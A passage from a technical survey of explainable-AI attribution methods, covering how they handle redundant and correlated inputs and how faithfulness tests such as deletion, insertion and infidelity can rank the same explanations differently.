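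High correlation alone was not enough to reverse the order of two features' importance. In the breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 reversed order 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, reversed only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important. For the same reason, none of the three correlated pairs in a dataset of Lending Club loans was unstable.

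Where instability occurs, it can affect individual people. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants.

### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. If two features play the same role in the data, their averages approach the same value as more models are added, and the analyst reports a tie. This gains stability but gives up completeness in the ranking sense, because tied features are left unordered. With a finite number of models, the averages are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst tests whether the difference is large compared with its variation across models.

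On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut reversals from about 19% to 4%. The hardest breast cancer pair improved much less, from 45% with a single model to 30% with 25. The reported rate falls to zero with 50, but only 50 models were trained in total, so there may have been no second, independent average to compare. Under the paper's formula, reducing that pair's rate to 5% would take about 120 models.

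The impossibility theorem requires only the Rashomon property, but several of the numerical results also depend on axioms about how models behave. One axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. Others specify how many splits each correlated feature receives. From these axioms, Caraker and colleagues derive that, in boosted trees, the first feature chosen from a correlated group is more important than the others by a factor of $1/(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

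At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a factor of 5.3, but the measured ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The paper adds a fitted correction and describes the numerical bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Its theory was also verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This establishes that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but measurements are needed to determine whether the axioms describe real boosted trees. The proof that averaging gives correlated features exactly equal credit relies on the same kind of axioms and also assumes that each feature leads in the same number of models.

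An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it can rank two identical columns equally even if the deployed model uses only one of them.

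## Controlled experiments in which the redundancy is known

Researchers rarely know every redundant input to a trained network, so they create the redundancy themselves and check how each method scores the redundant inputs. Some edit an image until it contains two parts, either of which is enough for the network's prediction. Others choose the task that a network learns, or set its weights by hand.

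### Two image patches that are each enough

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, planted two redundant patches in the input of a network trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of random noise, picked a class, and adjusted the pixels of two patches while keeping the network's weights fixed. Write $\Phi(p_1, p_2)$ for the class output with both patches on the noise, and $\Phi(p_1)$ for the output with only the first. They minimised two losses at the same time:

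$$L_1 = \ell(p_1) + \big(\Phi(p_1, p_2) - \Phi(p_2)\big)^2$$

$$L_2 = \ell(p_2) + \big(\Phi(p_1, p_2) - \Phi(p_1)\big)^2$$

The term $\ell$ pushes the class output toward a chosen constant. Each squared term is zero when removing one patch doesn't change the output while the other is present. When both are near zero, either patch alone gives nearly the same output as the two together.

Each squared term is also the square of that patch's leave-one-out score, so removing whole patches one at a time must give both patches a score of about zero. Khakzar and colleagues expect a good method to credit both patches equally, which is one of several defensible ways to share credit.

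Each method's score was the correlation, across images, between its total attributions in the two patches. A method that assigns attribution to only one of the patches in each image gets a low score.

In a second experiment, the researchers optimised one patch for the class under study and a second, "null" patch for a different class, with the constraint that the null patch leave the first class's output unchanged. They then measured how much credit the null patch received, averaged over 1,000 images, where a lower score is better.

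| Method | Correlation between redundant patches | Credit to null patch |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| FullGrad | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.68 | 0.05 |

Guided Backpropagation passes back a modified gradient, and FullGrad combines gradients with the biases of all layers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ weight the activations of a late layer by their gradients. The information bottleneck replaces hidden features with noise, except those the prediction depends on. Extremal perturbation searches over masks for the smallest region that preserves the output.

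Extremal perturbation behaved as its definition suggests, because one patch is enough to preserve the output. The search could also have kept part of each patch, but the strongly negative correlation suggests that it usually kept only one.

Guided Backpropagation had the highest correlation, but it also gave a lot of credit to a patch that did nothing. It may credit both redundant patches only because it credits everything that stands out from the noise. A third experiment, with two patches for two classes, supports this reading. The researchers measured how far a method's scores for one class overlapped with its scores for the other, where 1 means complete overlap. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.56 and extremal perturbation 0.04. Khakzar and colleagues therefore warn against treating credit for both patches as evidence of fair sharing.

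The correlation doesn't measure an equal split either. A method that always gave the first patch nine times as much credit as the second would have a correlation of 1. If a complete method gives all its credit to the two patches, and the total is the same in every image, then one patch gains exactly what the other loses, and any variation produces a correlation of −1. Splits of $(0.51, 0.49)$ in one image and $(0.49, 0.51)$ in the next would get this lowest possible score, although both are nearly equal. We can therefore infer little from the 0.21 for integrated gradients about how evenly the method divided the credit.

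The paper describes the null-patch scores as the null patch's credit relative to the total, but FullGrad's 1.00 and DeepSHAP's 1.03 would be easier to understand as ratios to the active patch's credit. A value near 1 would then mean that the two patches received about the same credit.

Integrated gradients provably give no credit to an input that the model ignores, yet the null patch scored 0.53. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the optimisation only matched the outputs with the whole patch present and with it absent. It placed no constraint on the half-faded patches along the path. For a small example, take

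$$f = x_1 + x_1 x_2 (1 - x_2)$$

at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. Switching $x_2$ between 0 and 1 never changes the output, but its integrated gradient is

$$a_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{6}$$

and $x_1$ gets $7/6$. The Shapley values, which do not depend on the path, are $(1, 0)$.

The comparison includes DeepSHAP, which is built on DeepLIFT, but no version of LRP. It covers only pairs of patches. Khakzar and colleagues found the losses hard to balance, and each additional patch adds more loss terms.

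### A duplicate that the network cannot use

Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that both has a positive correlation and gives little credit to the null patch. It did worse on DiFull, a test from *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* in which an image contains duplicate evidence that cannot affect the output.

The researchers arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, with the same class at the top left and bottom right. They passed each photograph through the network separately, with its own classification head, so the output for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. Any credit for that output given to the bottom-right photograph is therefore a mistake, regardless of how one thinks redundant inputs should share credit.

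The experiment used photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and generated 2,000 attributions per method. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter of the grid. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25.

Gradient methods and LRP were nearly perfect on the two main networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152. The gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero, and LRP cannot pass relevance to a photograph without a connection. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the network's output.

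Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. It averages the gradients over the whole layer before multiplying them by the activations, so every place where the same features are active receives credit. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

RISE did poorly even though it is a perturbation method like occlusion. It covers random parts of the image, here with 1,000 masks, and credits the pixels that were visible when the output was high. Irrelevant pixels therefore get credit when they happen to be visible alongside relevant ones. The difference between occlusion and RISE in this test is as large as any difference between families of methods.

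The researchers also varied $\gamma$ in LRP's gamma rule, this time on ordinary grids of photographs from four different classes, where every photograph can affect every output. With $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below, LRP's attributions were poorly localized, especially at the pixels. They were well localized with larger values and with the positive-only rule. The researchers think these settings work better because they suppress negative contributions, so the sign of the scores at the last layer carries through to the pixels. If so, LRP's good results come partly from leaving out some of what the network computes.

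LRP's success on DiFull also depends on how the network is built. If the same function is implemented differently, the positive-only rule can credit pixels that have no influence on the output. The researchers describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass. It doesn't test how a method divides credit within the correct quarter, where any redundant evidence that the network uses would be.

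### Logic gates and irrelevant inputs

Training a network on a logical formula gives more control, because the researcher can list every possible input. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) did this in *Saliency Methods are Encoders* with a family of datasets called ANDOR. Each input feeds an AND, OR or XOR gate, except for a few that feed no gate. A final gate combines the outputs of the other three.

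In the smallest version, each gate has two inputs and two further inputs are irrelevant, which makes $2^8 = 256$ combinations. A second version has three inputs per gate (4,096 combinations), and a third has four possible values per input (65,536). Each version can have AND, OR or XOR as the final gate, which gives nine datasets.

Redundancy is common in these tasks. When the final gate is an OR, it outputs true if any of the first three gates does. In the smallest version, at least two of those gates output true in 128 of the 256 combinations, and in those cases changing any single input leaves the final output true. An AND gate can also have redundant inputs, because when both are false, either one is enough to make its output false.

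For each example, Schwenke and Atzmueller worked out the smallest sets of inputs that determine the output, then checked whether a method ranked any needed input below the highest-scored irrelevant one. They assume that only one of several redundant inputs has to count as relevant, so a method can credit one and ignore the others without failing this check.

The study compared 12 methods on small convolutional networks and two-layer transformers. The methods included four LRP variants, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and feature permutation, which shuffles one input at a time. The study trained 33,600 networks in all, including networks retrained on masked inputs in a procedure adapted from ROAR. The main comparison used 233 original networks that classified every held-out example correctly.

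Every method sometimes ranked a needed input below an irrelevant one. Integrated gradients, feature permutation and KernelSHAP gave average scores most like the feature importances of a random forest trained on the same task. Only feature permutation ranked the gates consistently on average.

Some of these failures may reflect what a method measures rather than an error in measuring it. In the 128 combinations above, exact leave-one-out scores are zero for every input, needed or not. A trained network's outputs are never perfectly flat, so small irregularities would determine which inputs rank highest. A method that removes one input at a time would then fail the test even though its scores correctly show that no single removal matters.

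The methods did better on the more common class when the final gate was AND or OR, although the researchers had balanced the training data. They suggest that the networks may learn to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other. The scoring criterion could also produce such a gap. With OR as the final gate, true is the more common answer, and one true input to that gate is enough to produce it. A false answer can require five inputs, all of which must outrank both irrelevant ones. With random scores, a single needed input would pass one time in three, and a set of five one time in 21.

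Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that the order of the scores can carry information about the answer. When they masked the low-scored inputs and retrained the network, it did better than the remaining inputs should have allowed. On the simpler datasets, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP, feature permutation and deconvolution (an early backward-pass method) rarely produced cases in which identical relevant inputs led to different answers; no LRP variant was among these methods. On the hardest task, with four-valued inputs and XOR as the final gate, the effect appeared consistently for all methods.

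### An OR with an agreed answer

ANDOR checks only rankings. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared the attribution scores themselves with a fixed answer. One of their tasks is an OR of ten inputs, each coded as 1 for true and −1 for false, with an output of 1 or −1. They built a network that computes the OR exactly and also trained ordinary networks on it.

The reference answer gives each of the $k$ true inputs $2/k$ and each false input zero, where 2 is the rise in output from the case where every input is false. This equal split is a convention, and any complete method that treats identical inputs alike will match it. The table shows the mean squared error of each method.

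| Method | Built network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, two versions | 0.059 and 0.064 | 0.068 and 0.063 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Gradient × input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

A useless attribution that gives every input zero would have an error of about 0.09 if each input is equally likely to be true or false. Leave-one-out would have almost the same error, because its scores are zero whenever two or more inputs are true.

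With an error of 0.352, KernelSHAP therefore does worse on this test than assigning no credit at all, and worse than a method that misses the redundancy entirely. Noise from using too few masks is a more likely cause than the method's definition, because KernelSHAP would match the reference answer exactly if it used all possible masks.

Gradient × input had an error of 3.287 on the built OR, far above the 0.09 that zero scores would produce, so it must have assigned large wrong scores instead of the zeros it gives on the capped sum. On the built AND, its error was 0.094, which is what zero scores would produce. The two tasks mirror each other logically, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers wired the two networks.

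DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were exact on the built network but not on the trained ones, even though the trained networks had learned the task almost perfectly. One possible reason is that an OR of ten inputs is false for only one combination in 1,024. A network could get that combination wrong with little effect on its average accuracy, but that combination is also the baseline, so the mistake would change every score. The benchmark does not include LRP.

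### Recurrent networks with weights set by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, also built networks by hand. An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory, with gates that control what it stores. In one task, the network decides whether a string contains the letter *a* with a *b* anywhere after it, or one of three similar ordered pairs (*b* then *c*, *c* then *d*, or *d* then *c*).

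In the string "aacb", either a can pair with the later b, so the two a's are redundant, the b is necessary and the c is irrelevant. Hao built two networks that classify every string identically, one that keeps counters and one that steps through a fixed set of states.

On the counter network, occlusion and gradient × input gave both a's a score of zero and credited only the b. LRP also credited only the b, but for a different reason. Reading an a does not raise the counter that determines the output. It only allows a later b to raise it, and LRP assigned relevance to the letter that raised the counter. LRP therefore missed the a even in strings with a single a. Integrated gradients gave positive scores to both a's and the b.

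On the state network, gradient × input and LRP credited only the last letter, and integrated gradients followed no obvious pattern. For occlusion, replacing a letter with a vector of zeros returned this network to its starting state, which erased the effect of all earlier letters as well. Occluding the c in "aacb", for example, leaves only "b" and changes the answer to false, so the irrelevant c gets credit. The first a gets none because the letters after it still contain a pair.

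Hao then removed the highest-scored letter from each of 100 random strings, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair remained. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, epsilon | 64.3 | 96.0 |
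| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did hardly better than chance on the other, although the two networks give the same output for every string. This does not violate implementation invariance, because their outputs differ on the interpolated inputs along the integration path, which are not real strings. Someone with a trained LSTM would not know which kind of network they had.

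Recomputing the scores after each removal, rather than ranking the letters once at the start, helps with redundancy because once one of two redundant letters is gone, the other becomes necessary and occlusion can detect it.

The counter network also has an adjustable scale that controls how saturated it is. As Hao raised the scale, gradient × input eventually gave every letter in the test string a score of zero, while integrated gradients still produced non-zero scores at a scale eight times higher. However, the integrated gradients scores differed visibly between three networks whose counter steps differed by less than 0.001.

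Saturation also caused problems for LRP in a simpler network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's. Each a raises a counter and each b lowers it, so the counter returns to zero after equal numbers of both. A counter at zero leaves LRP no activation to divide, as with the switched-off hidden unit in the one-ReLU network, and all the letters up to that point score zero. Hao made the gates less saturated so that the counter would not return exactly to zero. At the least saturated setting, these zero scores occurred in only 0.2% of 1,000 test strings, but accuracy fell to 90.1%. Two other settings gave the same answers, with 100% accuracy, but the zero scores occurred in 22.0% of strings at one and 99.8% at the other.

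### Correlated inputs in geoscience

The experiments described so far make inputs redundant in the function. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) instead made inputs correlated in the data. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature on a coarse grid with 460 ocean cells, using correlations estimated from real observations.

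The target was a sum of 460 curves, one per cell, so each cell's true contribution was the value of its own curve. No cell is redundant in this function, but when neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, a network can predict well while relying on the wrong one.

They created nine datasets with increasingly strong correlation, used between 1,000 and a million training samples, and trained ten networks in each case, 360 in all. They then compared the attributions with the true contributions, and the ten networks with one another.

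Stronger correlation made the attributions' agreement with the truth more variable. Some matched it closely and others poorly, and the range widened sharply at the higher levels of correlation. The average agreement did not fall, and with 1,000 samples it rose at first. With a million samples, the networks learned nearly the right function and the spread almost disappeared.

The attribution methods do not seem to have caused the spread. Scores on two faithfulness tests, which compare attributions with the network's own behaviour, stayed about the same as correlation increased. Krell and colleagues conclude that the attributions described each network fairly accurately and that the networks had learned different functions. Attributions also tended to be closer to the truth when the ten networks agreed, so analysts can treat disagreement as a warning sign when the truth is unknown.

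Gradient × input and KernelSHAP gave similar results. The plain gradient matched the true contributions poorly, and LIME hardly matched them at all. The study left out LRP because an earlier benchmark had found one version of it nearly identical to gradient × input. The positive-only version had failed in that benchmark because it could not show whether a cell raised or lowered the output.

Scoring two-by-two blocks of cells instead of single cells substantially improved agreement with the ground truth, because errors between neighbours within a block cancel. Running KernelSHAP on whole blocks gave almost the same result as adding up the scores of single cells, which the researchers take as a sign that correlation was not distorting the scores.

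This result may only show that the networks had learned something close to a sum. For a sum with a fixed baseline, the Shapley value of a block always equals the total of its inputs' values. This isn't true for an OR of three true inputs, where each input scores ⅓, so two of them total ⅔ when scored separately but only ½ when treated as a single block. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, some of the same researchers found that the grouping could reverse the explanation.

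Two tests from 2026 also define redundancy through the data. *MCIR* gradually turns one feature into a copy of another. As the copy improves, scores based on simple association give it more credit, while the paper's own conditional score stays at zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* measures how much an attribution changes when the analyst merges redundant features, on the premise that perfectly redundant features should receive equal credit. According to the paper, SHAP and related methods may score them unequally.

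A model may use only one of two identical columns, so unequal scores are not always a flaw. Before using identical columns to test attribution methods, one has to check whether the model treats them alike.

### From planted redundancy to ordinary inputs

A planted example can disprove a general claim about a method. Grad-CAM credited a disconnected photograph, which shows that it sometimes highlights evidence the network did not use. Passing such a test proves less, because a method can pass by crediting everything or by happening to suit the network built for the test.

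Whether a method does better on built or trained networks can depend on the task. In another XAI-Units task, one input cancels the effect of another. DeepLIFT's error there was 0.175 on the built network and 0.061 on the trained ones, whereas on the OR its error was lower on the built network. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so that a single switched-off unit does less damage. Error rates on built networks are therefore a poor guide to error rates in practice.

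Khakzar and colleagues obtained their patches from a network trained on real photographs, but placed them on random noise. In an ordinary photograph, two regions that are each sufficient for the right class are rarely so separate. A dog's ears and tail, for example, might each be sufficient while also affecting how strongly the network responds to the rest of the body. None of these experiments measures how often such interactions occur.

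*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tested how well a trained classifier could use SHAP values to tell redundant features from gated ones, whose effect depends on other features. Given only a feature's SHAP value, the classifier was right 59% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common type. Adding the feature's separate main and interaction effects raised accuracy to 66%, and adding the total score of all the other features raised it to 97%. The labels came from the study's own classification scheme, not from planted examples, but the low accuracy with the SHAP value alone fits the earlier calculation in which the inputs of an OR and an AND both score 0.5.

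An analyst can check a single photograph for redundancy by using a mask search to find a small region that preserves the model's output, then covering that region and running the model again. If the output stays the same, the rest of the image contains enough evidence on its own, and a second search can locate that evidence.

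## Faithfulness tests that leave the model unchanged

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which different methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. The least compute-intensive tests for judging between methods leave the trained model unchanged and run it on altered inputs.

To see how these tests treat redundancy, suppose a review contains "great", "loved" and "film", and a model outputs 1 if "great" or "loved" is present and 0 otherwise. "Great" and "loved" are redundant, and "film" is irrelevant. Consider two attributions that both satisfy completeness. Attribution A gives "great" all the credit, with scores of $(1, 0, 0)$, and attribution B splits the credit between "great" and "loved", with scores of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$.

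### Removing and keeping the top-ranked words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores test a set $R$ of top-ranked words. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the standard definitions:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the test removes $R$, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the test keeps only $R$, so lower is better. Removing $R$ is the same as keeping all the other words, so the comprehensiveness of $R$ equals the sufficiency of those words. If they are enough to produce the full output, $R$ has a comprehensiveness of zero.

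Deletion and insertion tests use a growing set instead of a fixed one. Deletion removes the words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the words in the same order. If $S_k$ is the set of the top $k$ words, each score is the area under the curve of outputs:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_{N \setminus S_{k-1}}) + f(x_{N \setminus S_k})}{2}, \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_{S_{k-1}}) + f(x_{S_k})}{2}$$

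A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. During deletion, B's ranking produces outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A's ranking produces 1, 1, 1 and 0 if "film" comes second.

| Test | Better | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, top one or two words | low | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion area | high | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Comprehensiveness, top word | high | 0 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | high | 0 | 1 |
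| Deletion area | low | 0.83 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency and insertion cannot distinguish A from B, because A and B both rank "great" first and that word alone restores the whole output. Comprehensiveness distinguishes them only when the set of removed words is large enough to include both redundant words.

A's results also depend on how the tie between "loved" and "film", which it scores equally, is broken. If "loved" were ranked second, A would match B on every test in the table. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) breaks ties between pixels by their position in the image, row by row. With a similar rule for text, A would pass or fail depending on word order in the review.

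These tests use only the ranking, so B would keep its advantage if its scores were $(0.99, 0.01, 0)$ instead of an equal split. The tests can show whether a method found both redundant words, but not whether it divided the credit sensibly between them.

With more redundant words, an attribution can rank all but one of them first and still get the lowest possible score. Shanklin and colleagues note that the benchmark that introduced comprehensiveness also averages it over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Suppose a 100-word review contains ten redundant words. An attribution that ranks all ten first scores 0 at the two smallest percentages and 1 at the other three, an average of 0.6. An attribution that ranks nine of them first but puts the tenth in the bottom half averages 0, the same as one that puts all ten there.

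*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for insertion and deletion, and scores them by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. On this measure, A scores 0 and B scores 0.33. The paper also reports the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For this review, that change is removing both "great" and "loved".

### Scores as predictions of a change

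Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores by treating them as predictions. If the test subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, the scores predict a change of $\sum_i a_i I_i$ in the output, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i a_i I_i - \big[f(x) - f(x - I)\big]\right)^2\right]$$

In the review, $I_i$ is 1 for each word the test removes and 0 for each word it keeps. A lower score is better. The analyst chooses how to draw $I$, and that choice can determine which attribution scores best.

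| Words that the test removes | A | B | All zeros | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three, at random | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Any subset of "great" and "loved", equally likely | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Both "great" and "loved", always | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the test removes one word at a time, the output never changes, so scores of zero match the test perfectly. When it always removes both redundant words together, any scores for the two words that sum to 1 match perfectly, and A and B tie.

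The middle row has four equally likely cases. The output falls by 1 if the test removes both words and stays the same in the other three cases. If each redundant word scores $a$, the loss is

$$\frac{0 + a^2 + a^2 + (2a - 1)^2}{4}$$

which is smallest at $a = 1/3$. These scores sum to only 2/3, so no complete attribution can achieve the lowest loss. The linear fit to random removals gave 0.5 for the same function because it included a constant term. Infidelity has no such term, since the scores must predict no change when the test removes nothing.

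With ten redundant words and every subset equally likely to be removed, the test removes all ten in only one draw out of 1,024 on average. All-zero scores have a loss of about 0.001, whereas an equal split of 0.1 each has a loss of 0.27, because in a typical draw the equal split predicts that the output will fall by about half, but the output does not change. Ranking methods by this loss would therefore favor a method that gives every word a score of zero.

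Faithfulness correlation is similar to infidelity but less strict. It removes random sets of inputs of a fixed size and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in output, so the scores need only be proportional to the drops. With sets of two words, B has a correlation of 1 and A has 0.5. With single words the correlation is undefined, because the output never changes. "Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?" uses 100 random sets that each contain about 5% of an image's values. If two regions of a photograph were redundant, removing that many values at random would leave most of both regions in place.

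### Tests that share a method's idea of removal

Leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero on every model when the test removes single inputs, because its scores are the changes the test measures. Every complete method has an infidelity of zero when the test replaces the whole input with the baseline. Neither result is evidence that one method describes the model better than the other.

The replacement value can also favour one family of methods. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best rankings when deletion replaces features with zero. When deletion adds uniform noise instead, the best rankings come from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

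For example, with $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks higher. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ ranks higher. Gradient × input gives the same ranking as setting features to zero, and the gradient gives the same ranking as adding noise. Both methods describe the model correctly.

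Value Zeroing zeroes features and measures the effect on a language model's prediction. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), it should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability. The paper instead measures how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage.

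The supposed bound fails when inputs are redundant. If a method zeroes the three words of the review one at a time, every word scores 0 and the ranking is arbitrary. A random order has an average deletion area of 0.72, which is worse than B's 0.5.

### One model, three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a function of four inputs that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing inputs 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two inputs present, the output is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for inputs 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using single removals for infidelity and the top two inputs for the other tests:

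| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one test, and any two tests rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The function is fairly ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its output.

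A faithfulness test can be described by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses into one number. Eight existing tests have been described in these terms. Comprehensiveness and a common deletion test, for instance, both count a drop in output as favourable and differ only in which sets of features they remove.

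They argue that an attribution score can mean different things, so someone has to decide which meaning is intended before testing it. A's score of 1 for "great" is correct if it means that "great" alone produces the full output, but wrong if it means that removing "great" would lower the output by 1. B's score of 0.5 is wrong under both readings, but correct as the average effect of adding "great" when the words are added in random order. On this view, more precise measurement won't make the tests agree, because they test different claims.

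### Reasons for refusing credit

A practical setting can narrow the choice. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Official guidance requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored and doesn't let the lender omit a principal reason.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of a fixed length, the procedure always selects the one that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation that uses KernelSHAP's weights. A lender that checked the procedure with this test would therefore be certain to approve it.

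A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant to qualify. A reference profile close to the approval threshold suits both purposes. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor in their illustration.

The setting gives less guidance on how to divide attribution among inputs. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to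 check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Shanklin and colleagues point out that some penalties apply if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is ranked as contributing to it. If such a penalty added 8 to the log-odds, it would be the largest in the application, yet the notice would omit it. Shapley values of 4 each would put both factors on the notice, but the applicant would still need to be told that correcting only one would not remove any of the penalty.

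### A score for merging redundant features

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes a score specifically for redundancy. It assumes that one feature is a noisy copy of another:

$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\, Z$$

Here $Z$ is independent noise, and the copy becomes exact as $\alpha$ approaches 1. To merge the features, the analyst deletes $x_j$, adds $\alpha x_i$ to $x_i$, and computes the attribution again. The analyst also takes the original attribution and drops the score of $x_j$. The average distance between these two lists is the drift $\Delta_R$, and the reliability score is

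$$\frac{1}{1 + \Delta_R}$$

so a perfect score is 1.

This definition penalises an equal split. For the capped sum at $(1,1)$, merging produces a single input of 2, to which any complete method with a zero baseline assigns a score of 1. If the original scores were $(0.5, 0.5)$, dropping the copy's score leaves 0.5, so the drift is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.67. A method that gave all the credit to the feature the analyst keeps would have a reliability of 1. Adding the copy's score to the other feature's, instead of dropping it, would remove this penalty.

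The problem occurs even without saturation. In $f = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each feature contributes 1 and the merged feature contributes 2. The drift is 1 and the reliability is 0.5, even though the original attribution is uncontroversial.

The paper's appendix defines the score differently, comparing the attributions before and after the analyst replaces $x_j$ with the copy, without merging any features. If the two features are already identical, the replacement has no effect, and every method without random sampling gets a perfect score however it divides the credit. The paper also proves that reliability approaches 1 as the copy becomes exact, but the proof assumes that the attributions before and after merging converge, which is nearly the same as its conclusion.

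Its experimental results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. MCIR's drift is exactly zero on all three datasets in the main comparison, but the paper explains that this is true by construction. The same comparison also lists a drift of −0.29, although drift is a distance and cannot be negative. When the researchers duplicated a sensor reading, integrated gradients gave the original 0.42 and the duplicate 0.40. The paper counts this near-equal split as a failure, although equal credit is the goal stated in its appendix.

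A method that returns the same scores for every input also gets a perfect reliability score. The paper acknowledges this and treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient. In one of its experiments, such a method selected the features used to train a linear model, and the model explained none of the variation in the outcome.

### Randomising the weights

Weight randomisation leaves the input alone. The analyst copies the trained network, replaces the copy's weights $\theta$ with random values $\tilde\theta$, often a layer at a time, and compares the two attributions for the same input:

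$$\text{similarity}\big(a(x; \theta),\; a(x; \tilde\theta)\big)$$

High similarity between the maps is a bad sign, because the copy has lost what the network learned. According to Picard and colleagues, the test detects methods that depend only on the input image. For example, a method that only traced the edges of objects would produce the same map for both networks.

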